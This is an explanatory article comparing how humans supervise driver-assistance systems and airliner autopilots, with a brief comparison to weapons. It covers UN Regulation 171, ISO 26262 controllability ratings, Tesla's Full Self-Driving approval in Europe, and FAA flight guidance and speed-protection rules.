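# Human supervision of driver-assistance systems and aircraft autopilots, compared with on-the-loop control of weapons

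## What it means to supervise an automated car or aircraft

Driver-assistance systems in cars and autopilots in aircraft control the vehicle while a human supervisor watches, ready to step in if something goes wrong. The supervisor is the driver in a car or the pilots in an airliner. Most of the time the supervisor has nothing to correct, but regulators rely on the supervisor to handle the situations that the machine cannot.

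### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system using the idea of a control loop, from control theory. A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a device measures a condition, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does when it runs a heater. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves each action, as when a banking app prepares a payment and waits for the customer to confirm it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. Adaptive cruise control, for example, slows the car when the traffic ahead slows, but the driver can brake or switch it off at any moment. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time, as when an airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash.

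Loop terminology is at least sixty years old. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the American military to drop the terms, partly because a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it covers the whole job of driving, because the driver still steers, but on the loop if it covers only speed and following distance. The objection is fair, but stating which process the loop contains resolves it. For a supervised car or aircraft, that process is the control of path and speed, or whatever part of that the machine has taken over.

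Driving researchers use the same words for what a driver is doing at a given moment, whereas the definitions above describe how the system is designed. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) bases the three positions on whether the driver physically controls the car and how closely the driver monitors the situation. It cites an earlier working group that called drivers out of the loop when they were not "immediately aware of the vehicle and the road traffic situation". In that sense, a driver who daydreams while the car steers is out of the loop. Under the design-based definitions, the same driver is still on the loop but is doing the job badly.

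### Who watches the road

For cars, regulators mostly use numbered levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body, instead of loop terminology. The levels specify who does what. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, notes that SAE deliberately avoided the general term "control" in defining them. Engineers take that word to mean a circuit of sensors and motors, lawyers take it to mean a grant of authority, and the public may picture runaway cars.

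The J3016 standard runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning who responds when the system can no longer cope.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and controls speed | System | System, under set conditions | System, under set conditions |
| Watches the road | Driver, all the time | System | System |
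| Fallback | Driver, with or without a warning | Person in the driver's seat, when asked | System |

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the human's role in its *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "you ride" at Level 4.

Of these three levels, only Level 2 calls for continuous supervision on the loop, because the driver has to discover problems that the system may miss. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems under the name Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). It states that such a system may fail to recognise certain conditions. The system cannot warn the driver about a hazard it does not recognise, so the driver has to be watching already. Automated Driving Systems (ADS), the class that covers Levels 3 to 5,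 must manage every situation that one can reasonably expect within their set conditions. Only these systems may let the driver turn to something else.

A Level 3 user therefore doesn't have to watch constantly, but must be ready to take over when alerted. If the user doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane, as the international edition of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), illustrates. A Level 4 system reaches a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop, without anyone's help. Level 1 also requires a watchful driver, but the system controls only steering or speed, and the driver controls the other.

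A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so it can change during a trip. When a DCAS temporarily provides only steering or only speed control, it drops to Level 1. The level also describes an expected role, so "Level 2" means that the driver should be watching the road, not that the driver is doing so. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control, and who is still the driver despite neglecting that role.

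### What an autopilot does

An airliner's autopilot does less than its name suggests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats it as one part of a flight guidance system, which also includes automatic thrust control and a flight director that shows steering commands for a pilot to follow. According to the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a guidance document for manufacturers, the system exists mainly to assist the crew with basic control and tactical guidance. It can also reduce workload and fly a path more accurately. The crew selects a target, such as a heading, an altitude or the descent path to a runway, and the system adjusts the flight controls and thrust to reach and hold it. The mode is the setting that determines what the automation controls and what target it pursues.

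An autopilot will hold the selected altitude even if it is the wrong one. The guidance system also does not plan the flight. A flight management computer generates the route and speed profile, and the guidance system carries them out. The FAA does not require an autopilot to recover an aircraft from an unusual attitude, such as a steep bank outside the normal range of flight, unless recovery is part of its intended function, so some of the hardest flying is left to the pilots.

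Airline crews divide the work between two roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring, whom the FAA document calls by the older label "pilot not flying", cross-checks the instruments, the automation and the other pilot. The roles do not depend on rank, and a captain and first officer can swap them. With the autopilot engaged, both pilots are on the loop, so one may catch what the other misses, whereas a driver supervising a Level 2 car usually has no second person checking.

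### One intervention, step by step

If the automation goes wrong, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, and act on the controls. The vehicle then takes time to respond, because brakes need a moment to build pressure and a heavy aircraft takes longer to change direction.

FAA test procedures divide the sequence in much the same way. Testers introduce a failure, then look at the pilot's recognition, reaction and recovery. Recognition covers noticing the failure and understanding that it calls for action; reaction runs from there to the first corrective action. Together these make up the response time, and the vehicle's own delay comes on top. An intervention succeeds only if

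*notice + understand + decide + act + vehicle response < time available*

where the time available runs from the start of the fault to the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. Past that moment, even a vehicle that is already braking or turning as hard as it can will not escape.

A driver may have very little time to step in when the system fails. For example, a Level 2 car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead in its lane, and the system fails to brake. Under UN Regulation 171, a collision is imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it, so this example assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres, so braking must take effect within the first 60 metres, which the car covers in 2 seconds.

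The driver might take 0.8 seconds to notice, 0.5 to understand, 0.3 to decide and 0.3 to move a foot to the pedal, and the brakes might take another 0.3 to engage. These times are invented but plausible, and they total 2.2 seconds. The driver makes no mistakes but still hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h.

If the car brakes harder, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 56 metres. This extends the deadline to 3.1 seconds, and this driver stops in time. But if the driver was looking at a screen and took 2 seconds to notice instead of 0.8, the total rises to 3.4 seconds and the car hits the obstacle at about 41 km/h.

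The driver in this example had the authority to intervene but not enough time. The brake pedal worked throughout, and under the UN regulation a DCAS may not limit the driver's ability to intervene, and the driver remains responsible the whole time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) observes that a person supervising a weapon likewise needs both the time and a mechanism to veto the use of force. Whenever the steps needed to intervene take longer than the time available, the supervisor is out of the loop for that event, however the manual describes the arrangement.

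The time a supervisor has to respond depends a good deal on the fault. Aviation engineers distinguish a hardover, in which the automation abruptly drives a control to its limit, from a slowover, in which the aircraft drifts off gradually. A hardover is easy to notice but may leave little time to correct. A slowover can leave plenty of time, but that time may pass before anyone notices the fault. According to the FAA document, a sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant period without an alert. Height also matters, because an aircraft close to the runway has little room to recover. The FAA's tests therefore assume delays between recognition and action that range from three seconds in cruise to none just before landing.

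For a given fault, only some drivers will act in time, because people differ from one another and the same person varies from day to day. Regulators therefore speak of controllability, which UNECE defines as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs.

### Three ways to enforce the rules

Governments have three main ways of holding manufacturers to the rules for these systems. One, used under UN and European Union road rules, is type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. For a driver control assistance system (DCAS), the manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a country that belongs to the 1958 agreement behind the UN rules, and submits design documents and a representative vehicle. The assessment combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents with tests on a track and on public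 roads. The manufacturer must also monitor how the system performs in service.

The United States relies on self-certification: according to NHTSA, manufacturers test their own vehicles and must certify that they comply with federal safety standards. No official approves the design before sale. The government acts mostly afterwards. NHTSA can investigate vehicles already on the road and, if it finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard, order a recall, which obliges the manufacturer to fix the problem free of charge. A flawed system for keeping drivers attentive can therefore reach customers before a regulator has examined it. Type approval does require an examination before sale, though examiners can judge a system only from its documents and test results.

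Aircraft certification also comes before service, and it involves the regulator early. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a plan for showing compliance through some mix of analysis, laboratory work, simulation and flight tests. The binding rule for flight guidance systems is a single section of federal regulations. The FAA's much longer guidance document describes one acceptable way to satisfy it, and a manufacturer may propose another. Pilots take part in the evaluation, including tests with simulated failures, so certification examines at least some of the human steps in an intervention. But the rule on hazardous flight-path deviations assumes that the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time".

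The UN road regulation relies more heavily on its supervisor, the driver, but has less control over that person. It sets requirements for manufacturers' educational material but none for drivers, and it acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material. It also accepts that a DCAS may not fully comply with every country's traffic rules in some manoeuvres, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate.

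## What road vehicle rules require of drivers and manufacturers

UNECE says that under UN Regulation 171, the type-approval rule for Level 2 systems, "only a driver is in charge and responsible" for controlling the vehicle, even during a manoeuvre that the car starts by itself. Nearly all the regulation's requirements, however, apply to the manufacturer, which has to build a system that an ordinary driver can supervise and convince an approval authority that it has done so.

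### What the manufacturer must build

The central requirement is controllability, which means the driver must be able to intervene safely at any time, including when the system fails, reaches its limits or switches off. The design must allow for the driver's reaction time, though UNECE gives no figure for it. A manufacturer can meet the requirement by, for example, limiting how hard the system steers or adjusting the car's position in its lane.

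Even with limits on steering, a driver can have very little time to correct a fault. In normal lane keeping, a passenger car's system may produce at most 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, and it must take at least about 0.6 seconds to reach that. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If a fault made it steer to one side at exactly those limits on a straight road, it would cross the line after about one second. A driver with both hands on the wheel might correct this in time, but one with both hands in their lap probably would not.

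The driver must also be able to override the system at any time by steering, braking or accelerating. Overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control stays off until the driver restarts it. If the driver presses the accelerator, speed control resumes automatically afterwards.

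System boundaries are the limits of the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as a certain speed or quality of lane marking. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must alert the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a controllable way. If it detects a boundary ahead, it must alert the driver with "appropriate lead time". The manufacturer must list the boundaries that the system cannot detect and justify to the authority that the system is safe despite them.

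In UNECE's rules, "shall" marks a requirement that the system must always meet. "Shall aim to" marks one that it should generally meet but may miss in some circumstances, and "shall be designed to" marks one that examiners check mainly by studying the design. The rules use "shall" for the driver's ability to override the system, but only "shall aim to" for detecting the system's boundaries and avoiding a collision it has detected. Drivers can therefore count on being able to intervene, but the system may not always alert them when they need to.

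Manufacturers must take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse and against tampering. UNECE reasons that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less closely they supervise it. The car therefore has to track the driver's hands and eyes, warn an inattentive driver, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. UNECE concedes that this monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", so a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else passes the check. This is a serious gap because the regulation defines driver disengagement as being unable to perceive, plan, decide and intervene, which depends largely on the driver's mental state.

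The manufacturer's documentation and educational material must not mislead customers about what the system can do or how automated it is. For advertising, the regulation's introduction only advises manufacturers to avoid terms that national authorities have found misleading.

### From hands on the wheel to hands off

UNECE left several paragraphs of the original regulation blank, "reserved" for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the car initiates. Two sets of amendments, the 01 and 02 series, have since filled most of them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in an online archive of vehicle rules, describes the 01 series as covering system-initiated manoeuvres and letting systems skip the request to put hands back on the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, explains the 02 series' additions in its *Briefing*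 (2026).

| Version | Timing | Hands | Who can start a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In force September 2024 | On the wheel | Driver, by command or by confirming the car's proposal |
| 01 series | In force September 2025 | May be off on motorways | Also the car, on motorways |
| 02 series | Adopted June 2026 | May be off on motorways, even while the car starts manoeuvres; on elsewhere | Also the car, on urban and rural roads |

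The 02 series is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of an amendment, the period given in a United Nations (2025) notice on earlier changes to this regulation, so the new version cannot take effect before late December 2026. It also tightens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and handling risks throughout a product's life.

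Norway and China both questioned the pace of change at a January 2026 meeting of the UNECE working party on automated vehicles, according to the record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). China's delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's delegate raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. That explains why the amendments keep coming, but it is not evidence that the earlier versions work. The working party's chair then invited all delegations to send safety data.

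Norway's delegate welcomed the better monitoring but also raised a more basic objection, warning that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres may bring DCAS too close to ADS, which need no supervision within their set conditions. The working party adopted the draft at the same meeting.

ETSC makes a similar but more specific objection about towns, and it is right to single them out. When a car enters a roundabout or crosses a junction without the driver initiating it, the driver may have almost no chance to stop it unless they already have a foot on the brake and react very quickly. The rules call for advance notice of system-initiated manoeuvres, and the original text suggested at least three seconds where possible. That is ample for a motorway lane change, but at a pedestrian crossing the situation can change completely after the notice appears.

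Hands-off driving may spread beyond motorways. In May 2026 the working party backed a supplement to the 01 series that would allow it at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like roads". GlobalAutoRegs summarises these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier or other physical separation between directions, and no crossings or junctions at road level. The category is sensible enough, since such roads lack most of the hazards of driving in towns. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's expert called it incompatible with Chinese road classes, and Norway's asked what the safety benefit would be. The supplement went forward for a vote in November 2026.

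### A separate rule for cars that drive themselves

At the June 2026 session where they adopted the 02 series, countries also adopted a UN regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The regulation, No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Countries also passed 92 amendments at that session to adapt older vehicle rules, many of which assume a person at the controls.

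Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to show that a driver can deal with the system's mistakes. The ADS regulation instead requires the manufacturer to make a safety case that the system can drive safely by itself within its set conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

ETSC asks why regulators are expanding assisted driving just as they open a route for automated driving. One answer is that a human backup catches some errors, so a system that isn't ready to drive alone may still be acceptable with a driver watching. But this gives manufacturers an incentive to keep their cars at Level 2, where they can offer something that looks much like automated driving without having to prove that the car can drive alone. A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car overtaking on a motorway may feel identical to the person in the driver's seat, though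 only the Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching.

### Rating a hazard by whether the driver can cope

Approval under Regulation 171 covers functional safety, which concerns faults, and operational safety, which concerns situations that a system handles badly even when it works as designed. Manufacturers generally rely on international standards, ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO 21448 for operational safety.

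ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and estimates how many drivers, or other people at risk, could avoid the harm. The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. The higher the level, the more care the manufacturer must take over design, testing and protection against hardware failures.

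Take a fault that makes a lane-centring system steer sharply towards oncoming traffic on a rural road at 90 km/h. A head-on crash at that speed is likely to kill, so severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is E4. The rating then depends entirely on controllability:

| Class | Who can usually avoid harm | Rating of this hazard |
|---|---|---|
| C0: controllable in general | Practically everyone | No ASIL |
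| C1: simply controllable | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C2: normally controllable | At least 90% | ASIL C |
| C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |

If the car can leave its lane in a second, C3 is the realistic class and the fault is rated ASIL D. A manufacturer that caps the steering force so that more than 90% of drivers can hold the car straight can claim C2 and work to ASIL C. In the standard's table, severity, exposure and controllability numbers that add up to 10 give ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

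This method counts the driver as part of the safety system, so the standard requires less of the machine when the driver is more dependable. Yet evidence about drivers is hard to get. ISO 26262 accepts a trial in which 20 out of 20 people cope as support for C2. If the true success rate were 85%, all 20 would succeed about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the trial shows a rate above 85% with roughly 95% confidence, which is still short of 90%. Showing 99% with the same confidence would take 299 people with no failures.

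The standard also assumes a licensed driver who is fit to drive, not tired and obeying the law. That assumption was reasonable for a fault in ordinary brakes or steering, where the driver is already busy driving. It is much less reasonable for a Level 2 system, which may change how alert the driver is. A fault that is C2 for someone holding the wheel could easily be C3 for the same person an hour into a hands-off trip.

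ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the title *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise without any fault. For example, a system whose camera and software are working as designed could still miss a grey lorry against a grey sky. ISO 26262 does not cover such cases because it deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer looks for these weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, including foreseeable misuse by the driver, then changes the design or restricts its use, and tests again. The aim is to reduce the known dangerous situations and keep searching for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing cannot establish that all of them have been found, and in Level 2 systems the driver is the last safeguard against those it missed.

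### The United States and China

Under US self-certification, a Level 2 system needs no federal approval before it goes on sale. Drivers get features sooner, but much of the evidence about whether they can supervise those features comes from customers' use after sale.

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory national standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2, with a proposed start in 2027. The standard would be binding, whereas many Chinese vehicle standards are only recommendations. Like Regulation 171, the draft requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. At the UNECE meeting in January 2026, China's delegate said the country was still developing its standard and was closely following the changes to Regulation 171.

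### Tesla's route into Europe

The biggest test of the European rules so far is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, the second time it had renamed the technology, according to n-tv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026).

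Even the 02 series requires hands on the wheel in towns, so Tesla needed an exemption for hands-off driving there under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. Article 39 lets a national authority approve new technology that existing rules do not allow, provided it is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is at first valid only in that country. Other countries can choose to recognise it, and EU-wide use needs a vote by member states in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.

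Ford used this route before Tesla. Its hands-free motorway system, BlueCruise, has an Article 39 approval, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. ETSC (2024) was already urging the European Commission to stop such exemptions for hands-free systems in March 2024. The stakes are higher this time because of Article 40. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, once the EU authorises an exemption, the Commission must start adapting the underlying rules, which here means proposing changes to Regulation 171. A closed committee's vote on one company's product could therefore change the rule for all manufacturers.

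RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of examination. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, issued after a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles drove in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. This is a good baseline because it separates the effect of the software from that of driving a new car with modern safety equipment. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics. It also requires Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of annually, as is usual.

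RDW's main argument is that strict monitoring of the driver makes up for the extra automation. RDW softened its claim about the system's safety from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in its first explanation to "at least as safe" in the June version.

By then nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is weak evidence about fatal crashes. Dutch roads have very roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance, and a system ten times as deadly would have about a 30% chance of causing none. The total may also include kilometres driven with the system switched off, and it averages only about 600 kilometres per car, probably too few for drivers to become complacent. The record is better evidence about minor collisions, though how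 much better depends on what RDW counts as relevant.

Tesla makes the stronger claim that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with the system engaged than with manual driving alone, according to GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time*. But drivers choose when to engage the system, and may well do so on easier roads. The figure also measures the car and driver together, so mistakes that the driver caught in time don't appear as collisions. RDW itself says that the American and European versions are not comparable, which makes US results a poor guide to the European version and also weakens the case against it from US crashes. In June, ETSC noted a Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data.

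Nordic authorities objected most to speeding. Tesla's system had a "speed offset" that let drivers set it to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%. Reuters' *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* revealed a letter of 30 April in which the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed this feature. A second Swedish agency was still deciding the country's position. Regulation 171 supports the Administration's objection, since it forbids systems from letting drivers set a default offset above the speed limit. At a committee meeting in May, Nordic officials also asked about winter roads and whether the system's name misled buyers, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*.

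In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to transport ministers, ETSC asked for public, independent evidence that the system improves safety, and for proof that overreliance stays under control "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". It also asked who would investigate a crash, because Europe has no equivalent of the US agencies that do so. RDW's testing does not show whether overreliance stays under control, and could not have shown this before ordinary drivers used the system. A limited rollout with close monitoring might, which is a reasonable argument for provisional approval in one country but a weaker one for rapid approval across the EU.

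Other countries recognised the Dutch approval without waiting for that evidence. Lithuania was first, followed by Estonia, as ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reported in late May. By early December, twelve countries had recognised it, including Italy, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

Tesla changed the system under pressure from France, Germany and others. It cut the maximum speed offset to 10%, and the offset now resets to zero each time the car starts. The car also warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. The reset may answer the objection to a *default* offset, but even with these concessions, drivers can still take their hands off the wheel in towns.

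EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together account for about a third of that population, so approval without them would need the votes of almost every other country. Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed a fast approval in October. France, long one of the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout on French roads.

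The committee met twice without voting and then postponed its December session by two weeks, as Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported. It is now due to meet on 15 December 2026. At the start of the month, the Commission still said further technical changes were necessary. If the committee rejects the exemption, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

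## What aviation rules require of autopilots and pilots

Aviation rules, like the road rules for Level 2 cars, let manufacturers build automation that depends on a person to correct its mistakes, but they require much more of both the automation and the person. Design rules specify what an autopilot must show its pilots and how it must hand back control. Operating rules specify who can serve as a pilot, how pilots train and what each of them must watch.

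### Handing back control

The main US design rule for airliner autopilots is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* section (14 CFR 25.1329). The FAA rewrote it in 2006 because crews were struggling with increasingly automated cockpits. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) lists the accidents behind the change, including a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, that killed 264 people after the pilots and the autopilot worked against each other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted its own rule, CS 25.1329, to match, and the text proposed in its *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) is nearly identical.

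Each pilot must have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on the control wheel and one for automatic thrust on the thrust levers, so that neither has to let go of the controls to switch the automation off. The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the disconnect control failed. A pilot can instead override the autopilot by moving the controls by hand, and the autopilot must not create a hazard when that happens. In 1996, just after the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 descending on autopilot told the first officer to slow the descent, the aircraft pitched so sharply that four people were hurt. US investigators then asked for autopilots that prevent such upsets when pilots move the controls by hand.

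Disconnecting an autopilot can itself be dangerous. The autopilot may be holding the controls far to one side to compensate for a failed engine, or for much more fuel in one wing than the other, and the aircraft lurches when the autopilot disconnects. In normal conditions, the rule allows only a "minor" jolt, which is well within pilots' abilities to handle. In rare or abnormal conditions, it allows a "significant" one, which may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not demand "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected that the mention of injuries left too much to interpretation. The FAA kept the mention so that the definition would match its general scale of failure severity.

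The pilots may not know about the fuel imbalance, because the autopilot has been correcting for it so well. In its guidance, the FAA therefore asks designers to consider whether the system could mask a problem or delay the crew's response. It calls alerting the crew before such a jolt "bark before bite".

When the autopilot disconnects for any reason, both pilots must get a warning that they can see and hear and cannot mistake for any other. The cockpit must also show which mode is active, which modes are armed to take over next, and when the system changes mode by itself. The position of a switch doesn't count as showing the mode, because it shows only what the pilot selected, and the system may have changed modes since. Confusion between the selected mode and the active one has contributed to fatal accidents.

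The rule bans hazardous deviations from the flight path with or without a fault, though on the assumption that the pilot will correct deviations promptly.

### Guarding the speed

The FAA bases its speed-protection requirement on the premise that "reliance on flightcrew attentiveness to airspeed indications alone" is not adequate while the automation is flying. It adopted this premise even though airspeed is among the most important numbers in the cockpit and is displayed directly in front of both pilots, who are trained to watch it and have a duty to do so.

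An autopilot can let an aircraft become dangerously slow while following the crew's instructions. If it is holding a descent path and the engines are not producing enough thrust, it raises the nose to stay on the path, and the aircraft slows. If nobody adds thrust, the wings eventually stall, losing much of their lift. The rule therefore requires a means of keeping the aircraft within an acceptable margin of its normal speed range, and of stopping the guidance system from guiding it towards an unsafe speed.

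The FAA accepts three designs when the guidance system itself provides the speed protection. In all three, the system detects the problem and alerts the crew. It then corrects the speed, disconnects, or continues in the same mode. The last two leave the correction to the pilots. A manufacturer that relies on alerts alone should show that they come early enough for the pilots to act.

The FAA notes that standard stall warnings "are not always timely enough", and it has accepted a low-speed alert that sounds earlier, at about 1.13 times the stall speed. For example, an airliner that stalls at 110 knots with its flaps set for landing must approach at no less than 1.23 times that speed, or about 135 knots. If it then loses one knot per second, the alert sounds after 11 seconds, at about 124 knots, and the crew has another 14 seconds before the stall. The standard warning may come only 3% above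 the stall speed, which would leave about 3 seconds, and jet engines can take longer than that to build up thrust from idle.

To protect against flying too fast, an autopilot could slow the aircraft by climbing, but that would take it away from its assigned altitude and perhaps towards other traffic. When the excess speed is small, six knots for example, the FAA prefers the autopilot to keep the aircraft level and let reduced thrust slow it down.

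The 2006 rule covers new designs and some design changes, so it did not require retrofits to the existing fleet. In 2014 the FAA wrote that many systems in service still lacked the protection the rule requires, and that some would stay engaged until the aircraft slowed to a stall.

### Errors, alerts and the odds of a failure

Three broader rules apply to all cockpit equipment, including the autopilot. One of them, Section 25.1302, deals with human error. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously to the crew, and must let them intervene in a way suited to the task. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the kinds of errors that trained pilots can reasonably be expected to make in service, for instance by making a wrong entry easy to notice and undo.

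Section 25.1322 sorts alerts by how quickly the crew must react. A warning requires immediate awareness and immediate action, a caution requires immediate awareness and later action, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps later action. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Losing the autopilot triggers a warning, whereas losing automatic thrust triggers only a caution. Designers must keep false and nuisance alerts to a minimum, because crews learn to ignore a system that produces too many of them.

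Section 25.1309 sets the probability of a failure against its severity. The usual targets are:

| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work, clearly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much strain that the crew may not perform accurately; a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
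| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

A failure's rating often depends on what engineers assume the crew will do. Suppose that on the same approach at 135 knots, the aircraft slows because automatic thrust has failed and left the engines at idle. If the engineers assume that a pilot will notice the falling speed and push the thrust levers forward, the failure adds to the crew's workload and reduces the safety margin, so it is rated major and may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. If they assume that nobody will notice until the aircraft stalls close to the ground, it is rated catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion flight hours, which means the equipment must be 10,000 times more reliable.

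For the more lenient rating to be as safe as the strict one, crews would have to miss the fault no more than once in 10,000 times. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a miss, and no manufacturer is going to run that many. Engineers rarely put a number on the crew's reliability. They judge whether the crew can be expected to cope with the fault, and set the equipment's target based on that judgment.

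After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes raised doubts about assumptions of how pilots would respond, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the official findings. GAMA found in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) that regulators offered no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crew behaviour in safety assessments. It recommended that the industry develop a method that uses representative pilots and tests failures together with the other alerts and effects they trigger. Car makers face a similar problem when they rate controllability under ISO 26262, but drivers vary much more than pilots.

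### What the airline adds

Designers can assume a competent response partly because operating rules control who responds. US and European rules require at least two pilots on airliners. The European requirement covers all commercial jets and other commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025).

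US airline regulations require the pilot who is not flying to carry out the monitoring duties set out in the airline's manuals. These typically include checking each new autopilot setting against the display, calling out deviations in speed or height, and speaking up when the other pilot does not respond. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management makes both pilots responsible for the aircraft's path and energy, regardless of who is flying or how much is automated. It treats monitoring as a skill for airlines to teach and assess. It also encourages pilots to fly by hand, since manual flying skills fade with disuse.

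Pilots also train for a particular aircraft type and must then show regularly that they can still fly it. European airline pilots normally have a simulator check every six months. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's list of recurrent training topics, *AMC2 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*, includes an engine failure during take-off when the aircraft is already moving too fast to stop safely. An instructor can repeat this failure in the simulator until the pilot responds reliably, without putting anyone at risk. Pilots must also detect deviations by scanning their instruments and keep some mental capacity spare while flying by hand.

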